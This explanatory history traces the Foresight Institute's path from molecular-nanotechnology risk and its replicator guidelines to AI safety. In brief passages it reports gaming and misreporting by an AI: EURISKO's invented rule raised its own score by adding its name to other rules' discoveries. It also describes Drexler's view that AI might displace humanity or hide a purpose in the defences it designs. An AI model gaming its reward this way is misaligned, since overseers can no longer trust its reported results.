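# The Foresight Institute's move from nanotechnology risk to AI safety

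## What is the Foresight Institute, and what danger was it founded to manage?

The Foresight Institute is a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco that supports work on emerging technologies through grants, prizes, fellowships and meetings. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson started it in Palo Alto, California, in 1986. That spring Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular science book about machines small enough to build things a few atoms at a time. He expected such machines to end most disease and scarcity, but warned that some might copy themselves without limit and consume the living world. He and Peterson founded the institute to prepare for both possibilities.

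### Founders, members and activities

The Foresight Institute now credits Peterson and Drexler as its founders, while other accounts add James Bennett. The difference may be one of titles. The masthead of *Foresight Update No 4* (1988), an early institute newsletter, lists a board of three, with Drexler as president, Peterson as secretary-treasurer and Bennett as the third director. The institute's *1989*, an anniversary piece on its first conference, describes Bennett as a "founding board member" and Peterson as a co-founder. Bennett still sits on the board, and Peterson was interim president in late 2026. The institute describes Drexler on an undated archive page as no longer associated with it, though he took part in one of its launch events in October 2024.

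Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for human settlements in space. They wanted a smaller group focused on nanotechnology. The two interests were related because Drexler expected cheap access to space to be one of the early results of building with atomic precision.

Conferences soon became the institute's most visible work. The first, in October 1989, drew about 150 invited participants to a Palo Alto hotel, after an earthquake ten days earlier had forced the organisers out of Stanford. More than half of the talks that year dealt with policy, computation theory, social consequences and Drexler's own proposals, according to *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999), MIT Technology Review's sceptical profile of Drexler. The November 1998 meeting had about 300 registered attendees, more than 120 of them from academic or government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate in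 physics gave the keynote.

Since 1993 the institute has also awarded the Feynman Prizes, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, for progress towards building with atomic precision. The first went to a doctoral student, Charles Musgrave, for a computer model of a molecular tool that removes hydrogen atoms. The second went to the chemist Nadrian Seeman for building cubes and other shapes out of DNA. Two later winners, Fraser Stoddart and David Baker, went on to win Nobel Prizes in chemistry. None of this work produced the machines described in *Engines of Creation*, but the institute treated it as a set of steps towards them.

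The Foresight Institute now runs a broader programme, including its Vision Weekend conferences, technical workshops, more than 40 online seminars a year and a one-year fellowship for people early in their careers. It awards a second annual prize, for usable computer security, and makes grants to projects that use artificial intelligence (AI) to advance science and safety. In 2026 it opened two hubs, called AI Nodes, in San Francisco and Berlin, which offer project funding, workspace and local computing.

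### Molecular nanotechnology, assemblers and replicators

Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed ability to build objects to atomic precision with programmable molecular machines. The idea goes back to a 1959 lecture in which Feynman asked what people could make if they could put atoms where they wanted them. In 1981 Drexler proposed that engineers could start with proteins, which already work as molecular machines in living cells. They could redesign proteins to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions, use the results to build better machines, and repeat. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler took living cells as proof that molecular machines can build complicated things.

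The central device in *Engines of Creation* is the assembler, a molecular machine that builds structures by positioning reactive molecules under program control. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of one. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. Behind the box, a reader takes instructions from a molecular tape, somewhat as old computers read punched paper. Conveyors bring in energy and groups of atoms. The arm presses each group against the unfinished workpiece, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. Drexler assumed the arm would place about a million atoms per second. He reasoned that fast enzymes already process almost a million molecules per second, and that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move back and forth about fifty million times as often.

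An assembler can build things, but it can copy itself only if it has raw materials, energy, and instructions for every part of the copy. A device that carries both the machinery and the instructions is an autonomous replicator. In Drexler's version, the instructions are on a tape that describes the assembler, the tape reader, the chemical processors, and the tape itself. Removing any of these stops the copying, and the institute's later safety rules relied on this.

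Both devices are very different from what most scientists now mean by nanotechnology. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 for very fine machining, and laboratories later applied it to carbon nanotubes, coatings, particles and small electronic components. This work is materials science and device fabrication at the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre). It involves no programmable arm and nothing that reproduces, so a sunscreen containing nanoparticles may raise questions about toxicity but not about uncontrolled replication. In notes of a conversation with Drexler, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2015) recorded that "nanotechnology" now often refers to areas substantially unrelated to his proposal. The institute still had self-reproducing molecular machinery as a goal in 2026, though many chemists have doubted that anyone can build an assembler.

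### The doubling sum

Drexler based his warning on an estimate of how fast a replicator could copy itself. Each assembler arm would need about a million atoms and an onboard computer about 100 million, for a total under 150 million. He rounded this up to a billion to leave a margin for error. At a million atoms per second, a billion-atom replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, which is roughly how long a bacterium takes in good conditions.

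Ten hours contain 36,000 seconds, so there is time for 36 rounds of copying. If only the original did the work, it would leave 36 copies. But each copy also makes copies, and the population doubles every round:

number of replicators after t seconds = 2^(t/1,000)

After ten hours that gives 2^36, or about 69 billion. At typical atomic weights, that many machines weigh less than two milligrams in total. If the doubling continues, the replicators weigh roughly a ton after 65 doublings, at about 18 hours. After 105 doublings, a little over 29 hours from the start, they weigh about as much as all the carbon in all living things.

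Drexler's formula has no term for materials or energy, though he noted in the same passage that replicators need both. It assumes that each new machine finds everything it needs as soon as it is finished, at any population size. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), published fourteen years later, gave the first systematic estimate of what happens without that assumption. It examines in turn the limits on replicators that eat living matter.

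Distance would do little to slow the replicators. Drifting on the wind from a single site, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, but from a million well-spaced sites they would need only 40 minutes. Scarce elements are a stronger limit. Published designs for molecular machinery contain far more sulphur by weight than living tissue or rock does, and waiting for enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long, though a careful designer could avoid some of the scarce elements. Energy is harder to design around. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machinery dissipates about 100 megajoules. A kilogram of wood holds about 19, so replicators feeding on a forest would have to burn about five kilograms of wood for every kilogram of machinery they built, and they might run out of fuel before they had used up the carbon.

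The tightest limit is heat. Chemical work releases it, and the planet can only radiate so much away at a given temperature, so faster copying means a hotter Earth. If the replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds and the average surface temperature had to stay at or below 27°C, Freitas estimated that they would reach the heat limit at only 0.001% of the mass of living things. The remaining seventeen doublings would take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour without the limit. If the replicators kept warming to about 4°C, near the threshold of easy detection, he estimated that the whole process would take about 20 months.

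That is a large change from Drexler's "matter of days", but it depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler has suggested that very efficient machinery might in theory dissipate a thousandth as much, and Freitas calculated that the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the environment. Nobody had a design that efficient. Freitas did not rule out runaway replication, but he concluded that it would probably be slow and hot enough for a watchful authority to notice in time, which helps only if somebody is watching and has a defence ready. He thought replicators able to eat all kinds of living matter were very unlikely to arise by accident and would take long, deliberate effort to build. Freitas worked at Zyvex, a company that wanted to build Drexler's assembler, so he was not a disinterested party, but he published his inputs, so anyone can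 redo the calculation with different ones.

### Gray goo, existential risk and AI safety

Gray goo is the usual name for the scenario in which runaway replicators consume the living world as raw material. Drexler pointed out that the replicators need not be gray or gooey. The name was meant to suggest that they could outcompete life on Earth and still be less valuable than a weed. Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, but it did not catch on.

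An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Gray goo in its full form is an existential risk because it would destroy the biosphere that people depend on for food.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, unlike a system that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. *Engines of Creation* also discusses machine intelligence, mainly as a way to automate engineering design.

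AI safety is work to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of it. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, computer security, and rules for the organisations that build AI. The risk of losing control broadly resembles the replicator problem, because in both cases people build a capable machine and then cannot stop it.

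### Preparing for a technology while promoting it

Drexler argued that commercial and military rivals would eventually push the most useful technologies as far as physical law allows, although nobody could say when. He thought a local ban would only send the work underground or offshore. He concluded that people should prepare while the technology was still theoretical, and "Preparing for future technologies" became the motto on the institute's newsletter. A review published by Foresight International, an Australian futures organisation, describes the book's strategy as research, public education and building new institutions.

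Some of the preparations Drexler had in mind were technical, such as sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and assemblers that could make only approved products. Others concerned how societies make decisions. He wanted a large, open consortium to develop the core technology, so that governments would have less reason to suspect one another of building weapons. He proposed "fact forums", in which informed but impartial juries would settle disputed scientific questions before policymakers acted on them. Several years before the World Wide Web, he also hoped for a hypertext publishing system that would let readers see which arguments others had already refuted.

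The institute also campaigned for nanotechnology to be developed. In 1988 its newsletter proposed freezing tissue from endangered species so that nanotechnology could one day restore them. One benefit of the project, it said, would be to make clear "the lifesaving potential of nanotechnology". Drexler opened the 1989 conference by warning that "The U.S. must join in or risk being left behind." In 1996 the institute offered a $250,000 Feynman Grand Prize for a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, two of the main components of the replicator in *Engines of Creation*. James Von Ehr, one of the prize's two donors, founded Zyvex.

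The 1989 programme also addressed stewardship. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle spoke on controlling self-replicating systems, and another speaker asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology responsibly. But promotion and stewardship conflicted. To promote the technology, the institute needed to attract scientists, and by its own account gray goo became a major reason why many of them did not take Drexler seriously. They did not want to answer for dangers they thought impossible.

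The reasoning also has a gap, because if competition guarantees that the technology will come, it does not need an advocate. The best reply is probably that it matters who gets there first and how openly they work, and that a group with no stake in the research would have no say in either. That is a respectable reason to do both jobs, but it gives the institute no obvious way to tell when it should slow the work down.

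### Timeline

The conference dates for 2007 and 2010 come from the Foresight Institute's list of past events, and the January 2004 entry comes from its fundraising appeal, *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler publishes *Engines of Creation*; the institute opens in Palo Alto |
| October 1989 | First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology |
| 1992 | Drexler publishes *Nanosystems*, a technical treatment of molecular machinery |
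| 1993 | First Feynman Prize |
| 1996 | The institute announces the Feynman Grand Prize |
| 1999 | Work begins on the Foresight Guidelines, draft rules for developing molecular nanotechnology safely |
| April 2000 | Freitas publishes his estimate of the limits on runaway replicators |
| December 2003 | Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley debate assemblers in print |
| January 2004 | Donors match a $50,000 challenge grant in an appeal that names the guidelines as continuing work |
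| May 2005 | The institute renames itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute |
| 2006 | Last draft of the guidelines |
| October 2007 | Conference to launch a technology roadmap for productive nanosystems |
| June 2009 | The institute returns to its original name |
| January 2010 | Conference on molecular manufacturing and AGI |
| May 2024 | Workshop on AGI, cryptography, security and multipolar scenarios (futures in which no single AI system or group dominates) |
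| 2026 | AI Nodes open in San Francisco and Berlin |
| October 2026 | Allison Duettmann steps down as president and chief executive |
| November 2026 | Peterson is interim president |

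## Was artificial intelligence part of its programme from the start?

The Foresight Institute's founders thought about AI from the start, and *Engines of Creation* ranks it beside replicators as a danger, but it was a much smaller part of the institute's work. Before 1995 the institute's conferences, prizes and safety proposals dealt with molecular nanotechnology, while the founders and their friends worked out their ideas about AI mostly elsewhere.

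### Machines that design machines

The chapter on thinking machines in *Engines of Creation* comes before those on space, medicine and weapons. Drexler divides AI into two kinds. Social AI would deal with human minds, and a good enough system could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Technical AI would deal with the physical world and do the work of engineers and scientists. Drexler cared mainly about technical AI, since a machine could design a good engine without understanding people. The Foresight Institute notes in its history that he left open whether such machines would be conscious.

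One of his examples was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. It applied rules of thumb, and could also invent new ones and keep those that proved useful. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a science-fiction war game and won the American national tournament.

Drexler thought automated design would matter so much because an assembler could build nearly anything that someone could specify, which would leave writing the specification as the hard part. The design for a machine of a billion atoms has to say where each atom goes. He expected engineers to start designing before anyone had an assembler, and to test their designs in computer simulations. Companies and governments would have good reason to pay for this work, because whoever had finished designs when the first assembler worked could start building at once. Better design software would therefore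 make the arrival of nanotechnology more sudden.

Assemblers would in turn speed up AI by building smaller and faster computers. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster, so Drexler reasoned that an electronic device organised like a brain might think roughly a million times faster than a brain. At that ratio, a year of an engineer's thinking would take about 32 seconds.

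Drexler called the comparison crude, and it is, since it covers the speed of the parts but not whether anybody knows how to arrange them. He argued that brains already work, so engineers with good enough tools might copy their arrangement without first having a theory of thought.

### Two dangers and one defence

In the chapter on dangers, Drexler introduced replicating assemblers and thinking machines together, writing that both "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". He made much the same argument about each. Living things are far from the limits of what physics allows, and machines are improving faster than living things can evolve. A replicator tougher than any bacterium could crowd out natural life. AI systems that worked together as people do could out-think whole societies and, depending on their goals, might gather enough knowledge and power to displace humanity. Either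 could outcompete people without being better than them in any other way. Drexler concluded that people would have to find ways to live with thinking machines and make them "law-abiding citizens".

Drexler was at least as worried about governments. A state that developed assemblers first and had weapon designs ready could build a decisive military force very quickly. AI would also endanger the state's own people. Rulers have needed people as workers and soldiers, and he thought this gave even brutal governments a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. A government with assemblers and capable AI would no longer need them. He pointed out that totalitarian states had killed tens of millions of their citizens even while they needed labour, and feared that some would go further once they did not.

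To counter dangerous replicators, he proposed the active shield, a standing automated defence made of nanomachines. He compared it to the white blood cells of the immune system, an image later used in the institute's guidelines. He called it active because, unlike a wall, it would search for hostile replicators and attack them.

Shields would be hard to design because they might have to withstand anything an intelligent enemy could build. Drexler suggested that developers run a small-scale arms race in the laboratory, inventing both attackers and defenders until they found a defence that won reliably. They would have to explore a huge range of possible weapons before an enemy did, and the enemy might also have automated engineering. He therefore expected the defenders to need AI to design their shields in time.

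This makes the two problems harder to separate than the institute's later replicator rules might suggest. If people need AI to design the defence against replicators, the defence can be no more trustworthy than the AI. An error or a hidden purpose in the design system would end up in armed machines spread across the planet. The book's argument therefore implies that at least some of the work of making AI safe has to come before making nanotechnology safe. But the book offers many more ideas for controlling replicators, including sealed laboratories and assemblers that stop after a few copies, than for making a thinking machine obey the law.

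### The conversations with Marvin Minsky

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*, chaired Drexler's doctoral committee and sat on the institute's board of advisers. In a 2018 talk at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference, Drexler recalled that he and Minsky had discussed AI safety around 1990 and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. Drexler was only then finishing a developed version, a delay he called "decades of procrastination on something important". It was published in 2019 as a report on AI services.

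Drexler also gave the audience a reason for the long silence. For years, he said, one could talk about advanced nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and by 2018 the reverse was true. His account fits the history of AI, which lost much of its funding and credibility in the late 1980s. It fits his own career less well, because he wrote about superhuman AI for a general audience in 1986 and published on software agents in an academic book two years later. Molecular nanotechnology was also a risky subject for someone who wanted other scientists to take him seriously.

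Drexler recalled this almost thirty years later, in a couple of joking sentences, and did not tell the audience what he and Minsky, his thesis adviser, had concluded. His account is still good evidence that one of the founders thought about AI safety as a subject of its own while the institute was young, and that he then put the work aside for decades. The idea was therefore hardly part of anyone's programme.

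### Property rights for programs

The early work closest to present-day AI safety is three papers that Drexler wrote with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They appeared in 1988 in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection edited by Bernardo Huberman. The papers propose systems in which programs own things and trade with one another. Drexler and Miller called these agoric systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace.

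*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) starts from the problem that, in a large computer system, no central controller can know enough to direct thousands of programs written by different people for different purposes. Human societies handle much of the same problem through trade and prices, which let people act on local knowledge and still respond to what others need. Miller and Drexler wanted software to work in a similar way.

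The first requirement is encapsulation. Programmers often divide software into objects, each of which holds some data and responds to requests. Other objects cannot read or change what is inside an encapsulated object. They can only send it requests, and only if they hold a reference to it, which works somewhat like a key. An object without a reference to the file store cannot delete files, however intelligent it is. Miller and Drexler compared this protection to property rights and proposed extending it from information to the machine's resources, so that memory and processor time would have owners too.

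Prices then limit how much a program can use. Each object pays rent for the memory it occupies, bids for time on the processor, and earns money by selling services to other objects or to people. A program stuck in a useless loop will eventually run out of money and stop. A program that copied itself without limit would owe rent on every copy, and the copies would disappear unless somebody paid for them.

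Drexler and Miller (1988), in *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, gave algorithms for parts of this. An auction decides which task runs next, so an urgent task can bid more and a less urgent one can wait for a low price. Charging rent for memory solves a known problem in clearing it. A simple system deletes an object only when nothing refers to it, so two useless objects that refer to each other are never deleted. The problem is worse if they are on computers with different owners, because neither owner can see the whole loop or has much reason to trust the other's account of it. When each object must pay rent, the pair has no outside income to pay it with, so each owner can delete the object on their own computer without consulting anyone.

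The third paper is the most directly about AI. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) asked how people might use evolution to produce systems more competent than any they could design directly. They compared biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO. An animal in an ecosystem can do well by eating its neighbour, but a program in a market with secure property can gain only through trades the other side accepts, so selection should favour programs that others find useful.

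EURISKO had already shown what can go wrong without such rules. Lenat reported that one of the rules it invented rose to nearly the highest possible score. He found that whenever another rule discovered something valuable, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this kind of behaviour reward hacking. Secure ownership would have stopped that rule, because it could not have altered a record that belonged to another object.

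These limits on what one agent can do to another hold whatever the agent's intentions. But a program that cannot steal can still deceive its customers or profit from a badly set price, and encapsulation does not protect people outside the system who are harmed by a voluntary trade between two programs. The protection also fails if a flaw in the underlying software lets an object reach past its boundaries. Miller and Drexler were mainly trying to make computing more productive and AI more capable, and safety was a useful by-product of the design. The papers can hardly be called AI safety research, though they contain an idea that people later used for it.

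They were not Foresight Institute projects either. Drexler gave his address as MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. When Miller presented the work at Xerox in June 1988, the institute listed the talk in its newsletter under "other topics of interest to FI", separately from the talks on nanotechnology.

### Hypertext and the science court

The institute was more directly involved with tools for judging claims about technology, including the fact forums and the hypertext publishing system that Drexler had proposed in *Engines of Creation*.

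The fact forum resembled an existing proposal, the science court, in which opposing experts would argue a disputed factual question under rules like those of a trial. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz, who originated the science court, joined the institute's advisers in 1988.

Hypertext was meant to make refutations easier to find. According to Breeden's review of Drexler's paper on hypertext publishing, broadcasting is badly suited to complex argument, and a printed reply to a bad idea can take up to a year to appear. In the system Drexler wanted, a critic could attach a reply to the original text, and every later reader would see that it was there.

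The best-known attempt to build such a system was Xanadu, which Ted Nelson had been planning since the 1960s. The Foresight Institute had considered trying to fund a hypertext system itself "as a last resort", Christine Peterson wrote in the newsletter in October 1988. Then the software company Autodesk bought 80% of Xanadu's operating company. Autodesk's chairman, John Walker, said the account of hypertext in *Engines of Creation* had helped persuade Autodesk to go ahead. Earlier that year the developers had promised a first product within 18 months.

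They did not deliver it. *The Curse of Xanadu* (Wolf, 1995), published in *Wired*, called the project the longest-running case of "vaporware" (software that is announced but never released) in the history of computing. That is a little harsh on the later engineering. In *The Open Society and Its Media*, Miller (1994) described a system that he and his colleagues had running. Readers could follow links between documents, set detectors to tell them when something new appeared, and filter what they saw by the reputation of whoever had endorsed it. Filtering mattered because a popular article might attract thousands of replies, most of them worthless.

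By then the World Wide Web was spreading without most of these features, and institute members tried to add them. At a members' meeting in November 1995, the planned work included links that readers could follow backwards, filtering, and computer security, which the institute considered "important for safe development of nanotechnology". Ka-Ping Yee, who was affiliated with the institute, later presented CritLink, a tool for annotating any Web page.

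The work on fact forums and hypertext was not specifically about AI. Both could help people examine claims about replicators, drugs or thinking machines. This suggests that the institute had a broader purpose of improving how society handles powerful technologies, with nanotechnology as the most pressing case.

### How much of the early programme concerned AI?

The institute's newsletter gives more evidence of interest in AI than its conference titles do. The October 1988 issue listed "AI Directions" among several items planned for the next issue and carried an article by Ralph Merkle on how much a person can remember. Merkle drew on experiments by Thomas Landauer, who had found that people retain about two bits of information per second, whether they are looking at pictures or hearing music. Over a lifetime that comes to a few hundred megabytes. Merkle concluded that a machine with human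 abilities might need little more hardware than already existed, if someone knew how to organise it. The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle acknowledged, because it covers only what people can recall in tests.

Later statements make the interest in AI sound more central. The roboticist and writer J. Storrs Hall, who had moderated the first online nanotechnology newsgroup, listed AI among the technologies "Foresight was founded to watch" in a fundraising letter, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. The institute's blog post *Nanotech and AI*, written some twenty years after the first conference, called the question of which technology would come first a perennial one at its meetings. The history on the institute's website goes further, placing AGI and advanced nanotechnology equally at the centre of the founding vision. These statements describe *Engines of Creation*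 fairly, but they deserve less weight as accounts of the institute's early work because they date from a time when AI was already attracting much more attention.

The conferences of 1989, 1991, 1992 and 1993 were about nanotechnology or molecular design, and so were the first Feynman Prizes. *Feinberg Anxious for Policy Discussions* (Shafer, 1990) reported that the adviser Gerald Feinberg had called for the "broadest possible public debate" on the ethics of nanotechnology. In 1991, Drexler and Peterson published a second popular book, *Unbounding the Future*, with Gayle Pergamit. Its *Further Reading* list mentions AI among the topics of *Engines of Creation*, but its safety chapter, *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, proposes rules for nanomachines. Developers would keep experimental devices under control until the devices passed inspection, and the approved products would then be cheaply available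 to anyone.

The same is true of the more technical work on safety. Freitas and Merkle trace the safeguards for molecular replicators from *Engines of Creation* through later proposals for regulating the replicators. Russell Mills had already described the main engineering idea in the 1988 newsletter, where he wrote that people would not want self-reliant assemblers and would build ones that needed information, energy or other help from outside. The institute produced no comparable rule for AI in those years.

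This is probably partly because replicators were easier to write rules for. Drexler had described a replicator as a list of parts, so an engineer could ask which part to leave out. Nobody in 1990 had a similar description of a thinking machine, and the goal "make it law-abiding" gives an engineer little to work with. The agoric papers came closest to supplying a method, but they applied it to ordinary software objects and aimed at efficiency.

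The institute's founders were therefore thinking about AI from the start, although most of its work did shift from nanotechnology to AI. People who joined because of *Engines of Creation* had read that thinking machines might displace them, but they would have found plenty of advice from the institute on controlling assemblers and very little on controlling AI.

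## What did its guidelines on self-replicating machines require?

The Foresight Guidelines' central requirement was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Most of the technical rules served that aim. Developers were to make their machines depend on something only people could supply, and to prevent the machines from evolving. From 2004 the institute advised manufacturers not to use self-replicating machines at all. The rules were voluntary, and few organisations adopted them.

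### From Monterey to version 6

The Foresight Institute and an allied research organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM), held a workshop on research policy in Monterey, California, from 19 to 21 February 1999. Twelve people attended: Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson, James Bennett, Ralph Merkle, Mark Miller, Neil Jacobstein of IMM, the law professor Glenn Reynolds, Greg Burch, Tanya Jones, Ed Niehaus, Pat Parker and Philippe Van Nedervelde. They agreed on draft guidelines and planned to discuss them among the institute's members before putting them online. Merkle attached the draft to his testimony to Congress that June.

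The group was still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when *Wired* printed an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, in April 2000. Joy had spoken at the institute's first conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when he heard that molecular electronics had become practical. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics share a danger that bombs do not, because a machine that copies itself can quickly become many. He had reread *Engines of Creation* and now found some of Drexler's safeguards naive. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on the most dangerous technologies.

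The Foresight Institute invited Joy to discuss the draft at a workshop session in May 2000. Robert Freitas had already reviewed it, and Merkle and Jacobstein had revised it. In June the institute published version 3.7 on the web for anyone to criticise.

Jacobstein did most of the later rewriting. In version 4, which the Foresight Institute published in 2004, he turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, companies and governments. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, and the maximum for a company was 40. Adding up points suits quality control better than preventing catastrophe, because a company could build replicators able to survive in the wild, fail the two items that forbade this, and still score 30. Jacobstein said that precise scoring was not the purpose. Version 6, the last draft, followed in April 2006 as *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology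 Development* (Jacobstein, 2006).

### The rules and how each could fail

Version 3.7 has the fullest list of engineering rules. Its first development principle forbids any artificial replicator that can copy itself in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". This would rule out gray goo by definition. Proving that a machine complies is difficult because nobody can safely test a replicator by releasing it into every natural environment. Designers can, however, compare a machine's needs with what nature provides, so several of the other rules concern what a replicator depends on.

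In a vitamin architecture, the machine needs a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature. If it escapes, it uses up what it carries and stops. This protects well against accidents, provided the ingredient stays in the factory. A widely used synthetic fuel could leak into soil and rivers, as many industrial chemicals have. The rule also works only if the machine cannot make the ingredient itself. Since an assembler is supposed to be able to build almost anything, someone could give it instructions for making its own supply.

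In a broadcast architecture, the machine builds only while it receives instructions from outside. It carries no blueprint, so there is none to mutate. A machine that drifts out of range stops, and an operator can halt all of them at once by turning off the transmitter. But anyone who takes over the transmitter controls every machine that receives its signal. Encrypting the signal makes it harder to forge, but someone could still record a genuine message and replay it unless the machines check that each message is new. Someone could also turn a machine into an autonomous replicator by adding a memory and storing the instructions there.

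Under a related rule, designers should route control signals through the whole device so that its parts cannot work separately. This is meant to prevent a fragment of a broken machine from continuing to work by itself. It offers little protection against an engineer who can rewire the fragment.

Termination dates would make each machine stop after a set time. They are useful for machines that copy slowly, but much less so at the speed Drexler imagined. At 1,000 seconds per round, one day allows 86 rounds of copying, which would produce about two million tons of machinery if supplies were unlimited. If each new copy started with a fresh day, the copying would never stop. Evolution would also tend to remove this safeguard, because any machine with a broken clock would leave more descendants than its neighbours.

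The guidelines discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories because replicators that copy themselves with small errors and then compete could lose their safeguards, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The exception for laboratories covers some of the riskiest work, and a seal can leak. Freitas thought that deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps using evolution as a design method, were one of the few ways a replicator able to eat living things might come about. Version 4 is stricter and says that any self-replicating machines should be incapable of evolutionary change.

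Audit trails record what a replicating system has made. They would help an investigator trace an escaped machine to its maker and estimate how many others there were. They do not stop the machine, and someone who means harm can omit or forge them.

Jacobstein argued that layers of such safeguards could make a replicator "arbitrarily safe". If three safeguards each fail independently once in a thousand copies, all three will fail together once in a billion copies. Thirty doublings produce about a billion machines, so one complete failure would be likely. More layers would help, as long as no single fault could disable several of them. The calculation does not apply to sabotage, since a person who removes one safeguard will probably remove the rest. Jacobstein accepted in version 6 that a skilled and determined adversary could get around most embedded controls.

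### A blueprint that one error destroys

The most inventive rule required developers to encrypt the blueprint of any machine that carried its own, so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. A small error would then produce a machine that could not reproduce, instead of a slightly different machine that could.

As a toy example, suppose a blueprint consists of three instructions, written as the numbers 12, 30 and 45. Storing an instruction means cubing it, subtracting the previous instruction, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101. Reading it back means adding the previous decoded instruction to the stored number, then finding the only number from 0 to 100 whose cube leaves the same remainder as that sum when divided by 101.

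| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 12 | 30 | 45 |
| Stored form | 11 | 21 | 94 |
| Stored form after one copying error | 12 | 21 | 94 |
| Instructions the new machine reads | 74 | 36 | 38 |

The error changed one stored number by one, but all three instructions came out wrong. If the blueprint had not been scrambled, the same error would have given 13, 30 and 45, and that machine might well have worked. In this toy version, an error in the last number spoils only the last instruction. A real system would need to scramble the blueprint in both directions so that an error anywhere affected all of it.

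Ordinary encryption does not always prevent a self-replicating machine's blueprint from evolving. A simple cipher might add a secret number, say 50, to each instruction and store 12, 30 and 45 as 62, 80 and 95. If an error changed 62 to 63, the machine would subtract 50 and read 13 instead of 12. Small changes like this could still let the blueprint evolve, even though it was secret.

The machine must contain the key to read its own blueprint, so someone who takes it apart can decode the instructions, change them, and encrypt them again. The rule therefore protects against evolution but not against a competent engineer. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, found encryption the most interesting idea in the guidelines and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from hijacking them.

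### From confining replicators to doing without them

The rules in version 3.7 rest on the assumption that somebody will build replicators and need to confine them. That assumption came from the original plan for molecular nanotechnology, in which an assembler would make more assemblers until there were enough to build large objects. In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that self-copying assemblers were unnecessary. Simple nanoscale tools could build better tools, and a factory could combine many specialised machines, none of which could copy itself.

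The factory would join small parts into larger ones, using Merkle's scheme of convergent assembly. If each stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, thirty stages would turn nanometre-wide cubes into one about a metre wide. Output could still grow exponentially, since factories can make parts for more factories. But a machine taken out of the line would be, in Jacobstein's words, "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket".

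The Foresight Institute announced the paper in a press release, *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), and Jacobstein changed the guidelines to match. Under version 4, manufacturers should use no self-replicating machines, and the older rules on vitamins and encryption still apply to any that people build anyway. Besides giving safety reasons, Drexler and Phoenix argued that a self-copying assembler would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. This made the advice easier to follow, because a company would not have to give up anything useful.

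Version 6 also had to distinguish factories from replicators. Under Jacobstein's definition, an autonomous replicator must contain both the machinery to build devices like itself and the instructions for doing so, along with the means to read them. A bacterium meets both conditions. A machine in a broadcast architecture has the machinery but lacks the instructions, so it is not autonomous. A specialised tool in a factory lacks most of the machinery.

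The definition does not mention raw materials or energy, so it is unclear whether a machine with a complete blueprint becomes non-autonomous just because it needs an artificial vitamin. A factory that could build another factory might meet both conditions if the whole building counts as a device, but it is safer because it stays in place and needs people to supply it. A virus falls outside the definition because it uses a cell's machinery, yet viruses cause pandemics. The definition works well for identifying the machines that worried Drexler in 1986, but machines outside it may still be dangerous.

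Lewis (2009), writing after the last draft, repeated a complaint by the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt that almost half the guidelines dealt with self-replication even though the drafters considered it unnecessary and unlikely. Her complaint was fair as a point about emphasis, since Jacobstein himself wrote that the main risk of molecular manufacturing would come from its products, which could include large quantities of cheap, powerful conventional weapons. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed a large, self-contained factory under central control, partly to prevent people from making destructive products, but the Foresight Guidelines left most products unrestricted unless they threatened global security.

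### How much warning would there be?

Embedded controls cannot stop a builder who leaves them out, so the drafters also wanted monitoring and an "immune system", a version of Drexler's active shield. The main technical support for this idea was Freitas's study of runaway replicators, which had found that their waste heat would probably reveal them in time to respond. The institute circulated the study as *Thinking about nanotech accidents* and asked attendees of its next members' meeting to read it beforehand.

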